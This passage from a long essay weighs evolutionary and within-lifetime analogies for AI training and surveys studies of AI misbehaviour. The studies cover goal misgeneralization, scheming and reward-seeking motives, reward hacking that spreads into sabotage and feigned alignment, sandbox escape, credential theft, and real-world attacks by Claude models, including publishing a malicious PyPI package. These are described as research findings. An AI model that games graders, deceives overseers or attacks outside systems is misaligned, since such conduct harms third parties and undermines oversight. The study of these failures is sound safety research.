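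In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia says that selective breeding basically works, since people have bred loyal dogs and meaty livestock. Her opponent, Doomimir, gives cases where it went wrong. When people selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of breeding less. When people selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. The breeders had counted each hen's eggs, so a hen could rank highly by laying well or by bullying the others. In the 1990s the poultry geneticist William Muir instead selected the families whose cages did best as a group, and yearly deaths fell from 68% to about 9% within a few generations. Breeders can get the animal they want, but they may first have to find out which traits their measure favours.

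Simplicia's answer resembles Sotala's mapping and his argument about the moth breeder. She says that farmers breed cows for milk rather than for fitness, and that by the same standard nature bred humans to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease. Humans want to do most of these things, so selecting for something seems to have produced creatures that want it. She concedes that the results can surprise a breeder who has not thought carefully about what the selection rewards.

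Biologists can name the traits that selection favoured in humans because they can see the result. AI developers know which behaviour scored well in training, but they often don't know which disposition produced it. If human history shows that selected traits tend to last, that is reassuring only when training has selected the intended goal and not something that accompanied it.

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers and always choose the more pleasing one, which is also the more helpful one in 95 pairs out of 100. Training will then tend to produce a system that always gives the more pleasing answer, because it wins every time, while one that always gives the more helpful answer wins only 95% of the time. If the system's wish to please is as durable as parental love, it will keep flattering people. Sotala's prediction would be correct, because the AI would have kept the trait that training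 selected, but the developers would not have the system they wanted.

Simplicia's answer to problems of this kind is closer supervision. Natural selection favoured only genes that spread, whereas developers can check an AI's behaviour in as much detail as they like, which leaves less room for unwanted traits. This helps if the extra checks can distinguish help from flattery. A billion more ratings from the same raters would not help, because they would contain the same mistake. Even perfect raters would leave a problem if the helpful answer were always the pleasing one during training, because an AI that aimed to help and one that aimed to please would get the same scores.

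The critic who told Sotala that the argument from evolution requires no new drives gave a more extreme example in the same discussion, an AI that wants only to make tiny metal squiggles. As long as people can switch it off, it makes them happy, because otherwise they would switch it off and it could make no squiggles. Once they can no longer switch it off, it stops trying to make them happy. What it wants stays the same throughout. This deliberately strange example shows why the persistence of a value is reassuring only to someone who already knows what the value is.

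Sotala's point about competing desires also raises a practical difficulty. Developers usually train a language model on several measures in turn, so it may end up with mixed values, like a parent who also wants a career.

### A life as a training run

Pope compares training an AI to one human life. Reward circuitry corresponds to the reward function, a person's experiences to the training data, and the goals the person learns to the AI's trained values. Natural selection has almost no role in this comparison.

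His reason is that evolution works on two levels. On the outer level, selection changes the genes that specify how brains learn and what they find rewarding. On the inner level, each brain learns from experience over a lifetime. Selection never adjusts a person's goals directly. If we already know someone's reward circuitry, way of learning and experiences, knowing that selection produced the circuitry doesn't help us predict what that person will value. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that produces an AI's behavior.

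Pope uses the difference in speed between learning and natural selection to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. If a brain makes two adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while selection makes one. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Even if people passed on only one ten-thousandth of what they learned to the next generation, culture would still have advanced about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Pope thinks this fully explains the sudden growth, and that AI developers have no similar store of wasted learning to use.

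In the argument from evolution, life on the savannah corresponds to training and life in the city to deployment, when people use the finished system. Pope objects that ancestral and modern people are different systems. A forager who grew up 50,000 years ago and a woman who grew up in Osaka began with similar circuitry but learned from different experiences. The woman came to love ice cream by eating it. Comparing her with the forager is like comparing two AI systems trained from scratch on different data, so it doesn't show how a finished system behaves in unfamiliar conditions.

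If Pope is right, the persistence of human drives means that the reward function stayed much the same from one training run to the next, while the link between drives and fitness concerns something outside every run. Neither claim about human history would then be evidence of how well goals last after a system has learned them. Better evidence would come from people whose circumstances changed in adulthood, such as emigrants or people who suddenly became rich. Pope's own example is someone who grew up loving dogs and then gained great power over the future. He thinks this person would be very unlikely to erase dogs from existence.

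The distinction between a new training run and a finished system is less sharp for people than Pope suggests, because people keep learning all their lives and some technologies arrive partway through. Millions of American women took the contraceptive pill within about five years of its approval in 1960, and the older ones had grown up, married and had children before it existed. For them, the pill changed conditions after their goals had formed. But many of them had already wanted to limit their families, and the pill let them do so. Although births fell, their case fits Pope's expectation that learned goals survive new powers.

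Pope once estimated how much weight each kind of evidence should get in predicting how an AI's values will relate to what it was trained on. He gave about 60% to human learning, 4% to evolution, and the remaining 36% to other sources, such as economics and experiments on AI. He favored human learning over evolution partly because humans evolved only once, whereas billions of people have each learned their own values, and researchers can study them today. He later shifted a good deal of weight towards the AI experiments.

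However, billions of people are fewer independent cases than they seem, because nearly all have similar reward circuitry and grew up among others who had it too. One reader asked Pope whether a snake with human intelligence, raised in human society and taught chemistry, would share 96% of our values if evolution deserves only 4% of the weight. Pope answered that it would probably value very different things, because it would lack humanlike reward circuitry. The 4% described how useful evolution is as evidence, not how much genes contribute to values. But his answer also reveals a limit to his comparison. Human lives show how goals vary with experience under a single reward function, which selection had refined over a very long time, so they are much weaker evidence about a reward function that a developer wrote recently.

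Another reader thought the comparison was circular, since human values are by definition whatever humans learn to value. To avoid this, Pope compares people's values with reward, a standard separate from the values themselves. By that standard, people depart from what trained them. He imagines a button that would flood a person's reward circuitry but kill someone in their family. Most people would refuse to press it because they care more about the relative than about the reward.

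### What reward does to a learner

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, developed this last point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that a learning program uses reward to identify which of its recent computations led to success and to make them more likely in similar situations. In his view, many textbooks mistake what reward does when they describe reinforcement learning as producing a system that tries to get as much reward as possible.

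Turner's example is an evening out for pizza. Someone thinks that the shop is nearby and that it would be fun to see friends, then walks there, orders and takes a bite. The taste triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before it. It would strengthen the thought "this will activate my reward circuitry" only if the person had been thinking that, and most people don't. The person comes to like pizza and evenings with friends, and might also come to like reward itself, though Turner expected that liking to be weaker.

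The same should hold for a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. By the time the robot understands what the button does, it has already been trained to get rubbish into bins. It could seize the button, but then it would learn to press buttons and stop dealing with rubbish. A robot trained to bin rubbish therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks that people avoid addictive drugs for similar reasons. A person who learned by certain methods would eventually cross the world for cocaine, because in theory those methods try every action and trace every reward back to its source, but no real learner explores that thoroughly.

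This lowers the risk that an AI will take over its own reward signal and defend it against everyone. But it also means developers can't count on a system adopting the goal that its reward function describes, even if they wrote that function perfectly. If the goal is the only red object in every training maze, rewarding a system for reaching the goal rewards it just as strongly for reaching red objects. Sotala's inference has the same weakness.

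Turner's 2022 argument was mainly about programs that repeat what has worked, rather than programs that plan with a model of the world. Critics point out that people do plan, at least when a decision matters. Turner has since conceded that he had not considered how much a language model has already learned when developers begin to reward it. The text it was trained on describes rewards and AI systems that pursue them, so the model may already produce thoughts about reward that further training could strengthen. He now considers the direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it.

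### Byrnes and the story of Ev

Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that a human life is the best counterpart to a training run, but his analogy also includes the people who write the code. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) starts from a program that learns to play Pac-Man, in which one algorithm plays the game and another edits the first to improve its play. Many people compare evolution to the editing algorithm.

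In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a January 2025 review of the debate, Byrnes instead compares the genome to an AI's training code. Learning within a lifetime then corresponds to running that code, and an adult corresponds to the trained AI. In this analogy, evolution did the work that AI researchers do when they design a system. Its closest literal counterpart in AI is an automated search for a handful of good settings, which researchers sometimes run before the main training.

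On this mapping, values can go wrong because the drives a designer installs don't match the designer's purpose, or because the goals a learner develops don't match those drives. To show how this could happen, Byrnes replaced evolution with an imaginary demigod called Ev, who designed human beings 100,000 years ago. Ev wanted each person to have about as much inclusive fitness as possible, given how everyone else behaved. She gave people a powerful ability to learn, along with drives to guide it, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food that grows with hunger. She tested groups of people in Africa, adjusted the details, and then left until 2025.

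Sotala might tell Ev that people still enjoy sugar and sex, so her design is working as she intended. Byrnes agrees about the drives but thinks much else would astonish her. Some people care intensely about the position of Jupiter or a particular tattoo. Others dislike parts of her design and change them by taking Ozempic (semaglutide) to reduce hunger, Adderall to improve attention, or hormones to prevent pregnancy. She gave people curiosity so that they would explore their surroundings, but some satisfy it by exploring imaginary landscapes in video games instead.

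In the story, 5,000 generations are too few for any noticeable evolution, so the drives are exactly as Ev left them, and every surprise comes from what people learned and invented. Real drives may have changed somewhat over that time, but the assumption is useful because it shows that Ev could not have predicted modern life just from knowing that the drives would persist.

Byrnes thinks many of the changes lead towards more direct ways of satisfying drives. Ice cream, television and fentanyl all satisfy drives more directly than anything in Ev's test environment did. He accepts Turner's point that an individual need not want the strongest reward available, and says he has no wish to take cocaine. But he thinks that, given enough time and technology, whole cultures often drift towards things that stimulate reward circuitry. This has been only partly true of social drives so far, because people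 still satisfy them mostly with other people.

If Ev judges success by the number of people, she has reason to be pleased, as Cannell argued in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. Byrnes thinks we can't say whether she would be pleased, because she is fictional and would have designed the same ancient humans whether she wanted heredity of any kind or only DNA. He concludes only that she would be surprised, and that programmers might be surprised by their AI in the same way. Since a surprise can be harmless, the story shows how hard prediction is without showing that the results will be bad.

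A reader can fairly object that Ev was not very bright. In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia says that aliens watching ancestral humans could have predicted that the humans' descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun instead of gene frequencies. She is probably right, but those aliens would have had much more trouble predicting Ozempic or video games. Knowing a creature's drives helps predict the kinds of things it will want, but is much less help in predicting what it will do once it can invent new ways to get them. Byrnes hopes that programmers will be wiser than Ev, though he suspects that some will be careless and points out that Ev's mistakes are obvious mainly in hindsight.

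Ev also stayed away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can test an AI before its release and watch it afterwards. Byrnes doubts that tests will give much confidence. He has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can examine his own mind, yet he remains very uncertain what humanity will be like in the future. He takes supervision during use more seriously, and says that it makes a difference if people can keep it up. But an AI able to run a company has to keep learning things that nobody predicted, and the more of this it does alone, the closer its developers come to Ev's position.

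Optimists reply that people can often judge results they couldn't bring about. Byrnes, for instance, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is against making one. An AI that had learned people's preferences could therefore apply them to inventions no human had thought of. Byrnes accepts this for an AI with a robust wish to do what people want, but he doubts whether the wish would survive as the AI's ideas and options kept changing.

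### Where a human life is a poor match for a language model

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes gives another reservation about comparing today's AI with people. A language model first learns by predicting text, and it then writes what it predicts a person would write next. People do not learn this way. On Byrnes's account, they imitate others because they want to, and that desire comes from reward. A teenager may take up skateboarding after seeing an admired friend do it, but seeing a despised classmate do it may make them less likely to start.

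To show how much of a model's ability comes from imitation, Byrnes makes up some numbers for a hard mathematical proof. A random network has a chance of $10^{-50}$ of producing it. After learning to predict text, the model succeeds 0.1% of the time. Training on human ratings raises this to 1%, and training on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. Counted in doublings, the improvement is

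$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-50}} \approx 156 \qquad\text{and then}\qquad \log_2\frac{0.3}{10^{-3}} \approx 8$$

so about 95% of it came before any reward. The exact figures do not matter much, but if they are even roughly right, most of what such a model does has no counterpart in either natural selection or reward circuitry.

Byrnes also finds it reassuring that language models imitate people, because kind behaviour in human writing is not usually a first step towards betrayal. He expects this advantage to shrink as developers rely more on rewarding success. He thinks AI that learns from reward, as brains do, will eventually replace language models, and that the advantage will then disappear. Programmers would have to write a reward function that made kindness attractive in itself, and he says nobody yet knows how. If he is right, the comparison with a human life will become more accurate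 as AI develops but also less reassuring, because developers would have to give AI the equivalent of the social drives that natural selection gave people.

### Mowshowitz's reply to Pope

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, answered Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. Pope had listed three things that a developer would have to do to repeat what happened to humans:

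1. Deliberately build a second learning process inside the first, with an objective that makes no mention of human values.
2. Give the inner process billions of times more optimisation than the outer one.
3. Let it run without supervision.

Pope compared this to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers have nothing to learn from the explosions, because no sane company would use landmines that way.

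Mowshowitz thinks the conditions are much too strict. He argues that an inner process that arises by accident is as dangerous as one built on purpose, and that it need only be strong enough to matter, not billions of times stronger. The outer process can also supervise the inner one and still fail to control it. For example, selection has never stopped acting on culture. Religious movements that demanded celibacy stayed small partly because their members left no children, yet this pressure has not kept modern cultures aligned with reproduction. Pope replied that his list described only what would repeat the human case by the same mechanism, and that other routes to trouble would need separate arguments. That limit is reasonable, but it means his list cannot show that an AI is safe.

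Mowshowitz also questioned whether the idea that modern people are new training runs is reassuring. If they are, a system's values depend on the details of its training, including its data, its abilities at the time and the methods used. Developers keep changing all of these as they build more capable systems. Pope replied that a system's values could hardly come from anywhere else. Both accept that values depend on training, but they disagree about what this implies. The same human circuitry has produced monks, mothers of ten and people who play video games all day, which suggests that experience matters a great deal. This gives developers an opportunity if they understand how data shapes values, but it is a risk if they are guessing.

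Their remaining disagreement is about what counts as evidence. Mowshowitz asks us to imagine that civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and that people had consciously worked to increase their fitness. He argues that anyone who saw that history would surely worry less about AI, so our actual history should make us worry at least a little more. Pope thinks such a world is close to impossible, whether or not AI is dangerous.

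Suppose somebody thinks it 50% likely that learning systems in general tend to break away from their training as their abilities grow rapidly, and that humans were certain to do so if this tendency exists. If humans had only a 10% chance of doing so without the tendency, the human case raises the 50% to 91%. If they had an 80% chance, it rises to 56%. If they were certain to do so either way, as Pope believes, it stays at 50%. Pope's account of death and culture explains much of the human case without a general tendency, so a small increase seems more reasonable than a large one. Mowshowitz is right that "no evidence" is too strong unless Pope's account is complete.

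### Whether newer systems restore the second level

Pope's mapping depends on AI training having one level where evolution had two. One reader suggested that this no longer holds for models that write out a long series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If developers reward only the final answer, thousands of these steps may be unsupervised, which comes close to meeting Pope's three conditions.

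Another reader saw two differences between AI training and natural selection. Training can adjust a model according to what it wrote in its chain of thought, whereas selection had no access to what an animal saw or learned. A model also keeps whatever it has learned about human values after each chain of thought, rather than starting again from nothing. The first difference would matter less if developers rewarded only answers, or if models came to reason in a form that people could not read.

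How much of the second level returns depends partly on what the model keeps after it finishes reasoning. A model that reasons for an hour and then forgets everything resembles an animal whose learning is lost when it dies. If it saves notes for later copies of itself, it has something like culture. If it also keeps adjusting its own network after release, its values can change as an adult's do, through experiences that no developer chose.

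*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* proposes calling the common factor "slack", meaning how far an inner learning process can go before an outer one corrects it. Natural selection left an enormous amount of slack, because it depended on little about each life beyond the number of surviving offspring. Ev's absence also counts as slack. A model whose trainers rate every answer has very little, while one that chooses its own training data could have a great deal. The essay suggests counting the unsupervised reasoning steps between rewards, and training two agents, one with frequent feedback and one with infrequent feedback, to see whose values carry over better to a new situation.

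One commenter objected that measuring slack would not end the argument. Pope's side might concede if there were a lot of slack, but Yudkowsky's side would not concede if there were little, because they also doubt that developers can or will use the control they have. The measurement would still help to decide between mappings, since AI training resembles a closely supervised childhood more than evolution if there is little slack, and starts to resemble Ev's experiment if there is a lot.

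No single comparison suits every AI system. Reward circuitry is a closer counterpart than fitness to the part of training that uses rewards, because both the circuitry and that training adjust the learner itself. Ev's story becomes more relevant the longer a system learns and acts without supervision. Developers can usefully compare a system's traits with those that selection favoured once they know what their training selected, but they can't use the comparison to find that out. Fitness is still useful for the more limited point that a process can shape a creature by one measure without making it pursue that measure.

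| What stands for the objective | What stands for trained values | What human history then shows | What would count against the mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive fitness | Drives such as hunger and sexual desire | The drives mostly persisted, while their links to reproduction changed by very different amounts | Training usually makes AI systems pursue the outer objective itself |
| Traits that selection favoured, such as care for offspring | The same traits in people today | Traits that a process selects can last through great changes in ability | Training often instils something that merely accompanied the intended goal |
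| Reward circuitry | The goals that a person learns in life | People usually value things they have found rewarding, but seldom reward above all else | An AI's values have little to do with its rewards, for instance because they come mainly from imitation |
| A designer's purpose, which the installed drives are meant to serve | The goals that adults pursue after the designer has left | Unchanged drives can lead to behaviour that the designer would not have predicted | AI systems that learn for a long time without supervision still behave as their developers expected |

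## What trained AI systems show about the right comparison

Researchers can examine a trained AI system in ways they can't examine early humans. They know what the training rewarded, and they can test the finished system in new conditions or train another copy differently to see what changes. The questions about hunger and sexual desire also apply to AI systems: what did the process reward, what disposition did the system learn, did that disposition persist in new conditions, and did acting on it still serve the goal its developers intended?

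### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran what has become the standard early experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Only the coin brought a reward, which was 10. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level. After the agent had become good at the game, the researchers moved the coin to random places within its reach. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

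The agent kept its skill and its habit of running right, but running right no longer reliably led it to the coin. Nothing inside the agent had changed, so this is a clear case of a disposition that stays the same but no longer reliably serves the intended goal.

An agent can also hit a coin by accident, which makes the raw scores misleading. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% in which a baseline agent did. The difference may reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

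When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and more variation helped further. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, scattered coins over the rightmost fifth of the level and found that the agent then sought coins anywhere in it.

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other tasks:

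| Rewarded for | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Reaching a yellow line | Yellow line only | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually chose the gem (89% of the time) |
| Opening chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

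The agent's behavior was harder to correct in the cheese task than in the coin task, because it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area. Collecting keys is the closest of these behaviors to a human drive. Like sugar for early humans, keys were scarce and useful while the agent was learning, and it kept collecting them even when it had more than it could use.

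Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to people shaped by evolution. CoinRun fits the comparison of fitness with the outer objective, since the agent did not come to pursue what the reward measured. But it fits the comparison with a single human life equally well, because the rewards adjusted one network, much as reward circuitry adjusts one brain. It even fits Sotala's comparison, though discouragingly, since training favoured running right and the agent kept running right. The experiment doesn't show which comparison is right, but it does show that developers who know which two things coincide in training can sometimes separate them with little effort.

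### Motives that earn the same reward

It was easy to guess what the CoinRun agent might have learned instead. A language model could behave well in training for many more reasons, and its behaviour there may not reveal which one applies. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to think about these reasons by treating an AI's behaviour as the product of many patterns of computation inside it. Training strengthens a pattern when the behaviour it produces earns reward, so the patterns that last tend to be those that cause their own strengthening. The paper defines a motivation as a pattern that favours actions the system expects to lead to a particular result.

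Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of an AI that learns to write code. It gets reward for passing tests and for a good score from another model that rates its work, and some of the tests contain mistakes. An AI that only wants to write correct code will fail the mistaken tests, so it gets a little less reward than it could. They describe several motivations that could lead an AI to get the maximum reward. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself. A schemer seeks reward as a means to something it can get only if it still has influence after training, such as power in the distant future. A kludge combines narrower motives, such as passing tests where there are tests and pleasing the rater where there is one.

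These systems could look identical in training and then act very differently. A reward-seeker would probably keep following whatever incentives it meets, while a schemer would try to gain power. A kludge's behaviour would depend on the motivations it combines. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds AIs that simply want to be deployed, and groups them with reward-seekers as "fitness-seekers". Developers could tell some of these apart by credibly offering a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept the offer, but an AI that wants to be deployed should refuse because accepting would reveal its misalignment.

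Rewards are only half of the model. The other half is how likely each motivation was to begin with, which depends on things such as the human writing a model learned from and how simple the motivation is. An invented example shows how the two combine. Suppose that wanting to write correct code starts with 90% of the influence on an AI's behaviour and wanting reward starts with 10%, and that the influence of each grows in proportion to the reward it earns. If $a$ is what the honest motive earns as a share of what reward-seeking earns, the ratio of their influence after $n$ rounds of training is

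$$\frac{I_n}{R_n} = \frac{0.9}{0.1}\,a^n$$

If mistaken tests reduce the honest motive's reward by 2%, $a$ is 0.98, and the two motives have equal influence after about 109 rounds. If developers repair most of the tests and the loss falls to 0.1%, it takes about 2,200 rounds. Real networks don't keep their motives separate like this, but the example shows how a small flaw in the rewards could have very little effect in a short training run and a large effect in a long one.

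People are kludges in this scheme because they have drives such as hunger and affection instead of a desire for fitness. Another Redwood Research essay, *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, uses hunger as a hopeful example because it is now fairly cheap to satisfy. It suggests that developers might likewise satisfy an AI's unintended preferences where this takes few resources, so that the AI has no need to evade their control.

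The behavioural selection model applies the logic of natural selection to patterns inside one network. Within-lifetime learning also happens inside one network, so the model does not favour either comparison. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post, says that the model's most important omission is reflection. An AI that thinks about its own motives might change them, as people do when they take a vow of celibacy.

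### Siding with the grader

People did not come to pursue fitness, so evidence that AI systems come to pursue their rewards would count against comparing fitness with the outer objective. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence in how models respond to a grader, the program or model that scores their answers. In one test, they asked a model for a random odd number. The prompt also contained apparently stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

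Models can be suspicious of what a prompt tells them, so Højmark and colleagues changed their beliefs through training. They trained two copies of the same model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. Then both copies wrote code. If $f$ is the compact style, $G$ the grader and $D$ the rival authority, the measure is

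$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The symbol $\neg f$ stands for the ordinary style. If one copy used the compact style in 80% of its programs and the other in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed the rival authority would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues measured this at several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. The gap tended to grow during the run. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed close to zero, so the model had not simply become more obedient in general.

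The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. Late in training, whether the model kept its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on models that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to cheat for reward. For one model, the gap was 86 points, up from 33 before that training. The gap changed far less for a second model, which matched Redwood Research's own view that this model had learned cheating less thoroughly.

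These results suggest that training can push a system towards pursuing the measure used to train it. Natural selection hardly did this with people. One likely reason is that a language model is trained on text about graders and can work out what they want, whereas no early human had the concept of fitness. The model resembles a student who learns to write whatever the examiner likes, so a human life is a better comparison here than human evolution. But the tests do not show whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, or how o3 behaved after safety training.

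### Cheating that spread to other behaviour

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by making a program falsely report that it has passed its tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack. They told a model about such tricks, through documents or its instructions, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic where the tricks worked, and the model learned to use them.

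The model also began to misbehave in ways that the tasks had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When MacDiarmid and colleagues gave it safety research to work on, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it kept misbehaving when it worked on tasks alone.

The framing of the tasks changed what the model learned. When the instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated nearly all the time, but the wider misconduct fell by 75–90%. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes the technique more generally. To keep a model from picking up a bad habit, developers ask for it during training, with an instruction such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests", and leave the instruction out afterwards.

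One explanation, which Anthropic calls the persona selection model, is that a language model learns about characters from human writing and plays a character whose traits largely determine how the assistant behaves. *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* applies this explanation to cheating. Human writing contains very few AIs that cheat on tests but are otherwise good, so a model that cheats becomes more likely to play a character that is bad in other ways too. If the instructions allow cheating, the cheating no longer suggests a bad character.

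The same cheating earned the same reward under both instructions, so the reward alone cannot explain the difference. This makes fitness a poor comparison, because selection depended on how many descendants people left, regardless of what they were thinking. Turner's account of reward explains the difference better, because if reward strengthens the thoughts that led to an act, a model that cheats because it has permission will learn something different from one that cheats against its instructions.

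The technique has limits. *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* notes that some misalignment remained in the 2025 study and that the models still cheated after training. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* suggests that the technique may be no better than other remedies when developers have only a general idea of what they want to prevent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misalignment, so that it reappears only in certain contexts.

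In August 2026, some of the same researchers repeated the exercise at a larger scale. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew a model could cheat. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), stole login details and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks.

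But the model appeared well behaved in tests that had no obvious grader and no reward for misconduct. Qi and colleagues found no signs that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. The 2025 model, by contrast, did attempt sabotage. So training that rewards cheating can lead to a generally bad character or to a narrower pursuit of high scores, and nobody can yet predict which. A contributor to *Alex Mallen's Shortform* judged that real systems fall somewhere between a kludge of proxies and explicit reward-seeking.

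### Attacks on real systems

Some models have done harm outside simulations. Anthropic investigated four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its Claude models were taking part in security exercises that required them to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours at a time and attacked systems that belonged to outsiders.

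In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation.

Anthropic doubted that this belief fully explained what the model did. When researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers also replayed the moment when it was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. These signs made it more likely to say that the target might be real, from about 11% of replays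 to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. Telling it outright that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but it still looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of the replays.

The model's recent actions seemed to make it more likely to continue. It stopped 90% of the time when the researchers reminded it of the task's limits immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder.

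Claude Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company, but it behaved differently. Its output identified the company as real, but it acted on the assumption that the exercise permitted the attack. In replays, adding more evidence that the company was real had no effect. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

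Pope objects that modern people are new training runs, not finished systems in new conditions. The models in these incidents were finished systems, which answers the objection. Their persistence was useful in exercises but did harm when it carried over to the open internet, so in this respect they resemble emigrants more than later generations. The cases also fit Byrnes's story of Ev, since Anthropic had never tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

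The models may have learned a belief as well as a motive. Many of Anthropic's training tasks use simulated websites and programs, so a model may learn to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. Mythos 5 used this assumption to justify reckless or dishonest acts in about 0.025% of its training episodes, and it was right that those episodes were simulated. If the models kept the assumption outside training, the distribution shift would have made it false. However, Anthropic did not find a single root cause, and this behaviour became rarer as training went on.

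Anthropic found that it could change the behaviour. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on tasks that taught appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model for giving up. It instead released a version trained without these tasks, partly because its employees found that version more usable, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This supports MacAskill's point that developers can correct a system in ways that evolution could not.

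Newer models also cause serious harm less often. In 150 simulated runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The test may overstate the danger, because whenever the models did serious harm, they also correctly called the situation fake in some way.

### Teaching principles and reasons

Developers can also describe the motives they want and train a model on the description. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public account of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. But OpenAI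 still sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct a model, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's earlier statement, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, said that benefiting humanity was the company's own goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously.

The Model Spec is evidence of the goal OpenAI intends for its models, not of the values they acquire in training. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully live up to the new version and is exploring training methods to help them absorb its principles. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version much like the old one. He complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases.

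In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional situations that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. Training it on examples that also included the AI's ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%.

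Training was even more efficient with conversations in which the AI faced no temptation itself but advised a user who did. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the closer examples. The quality of the reasons again mattered. In the last step of preparing the advice, a model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

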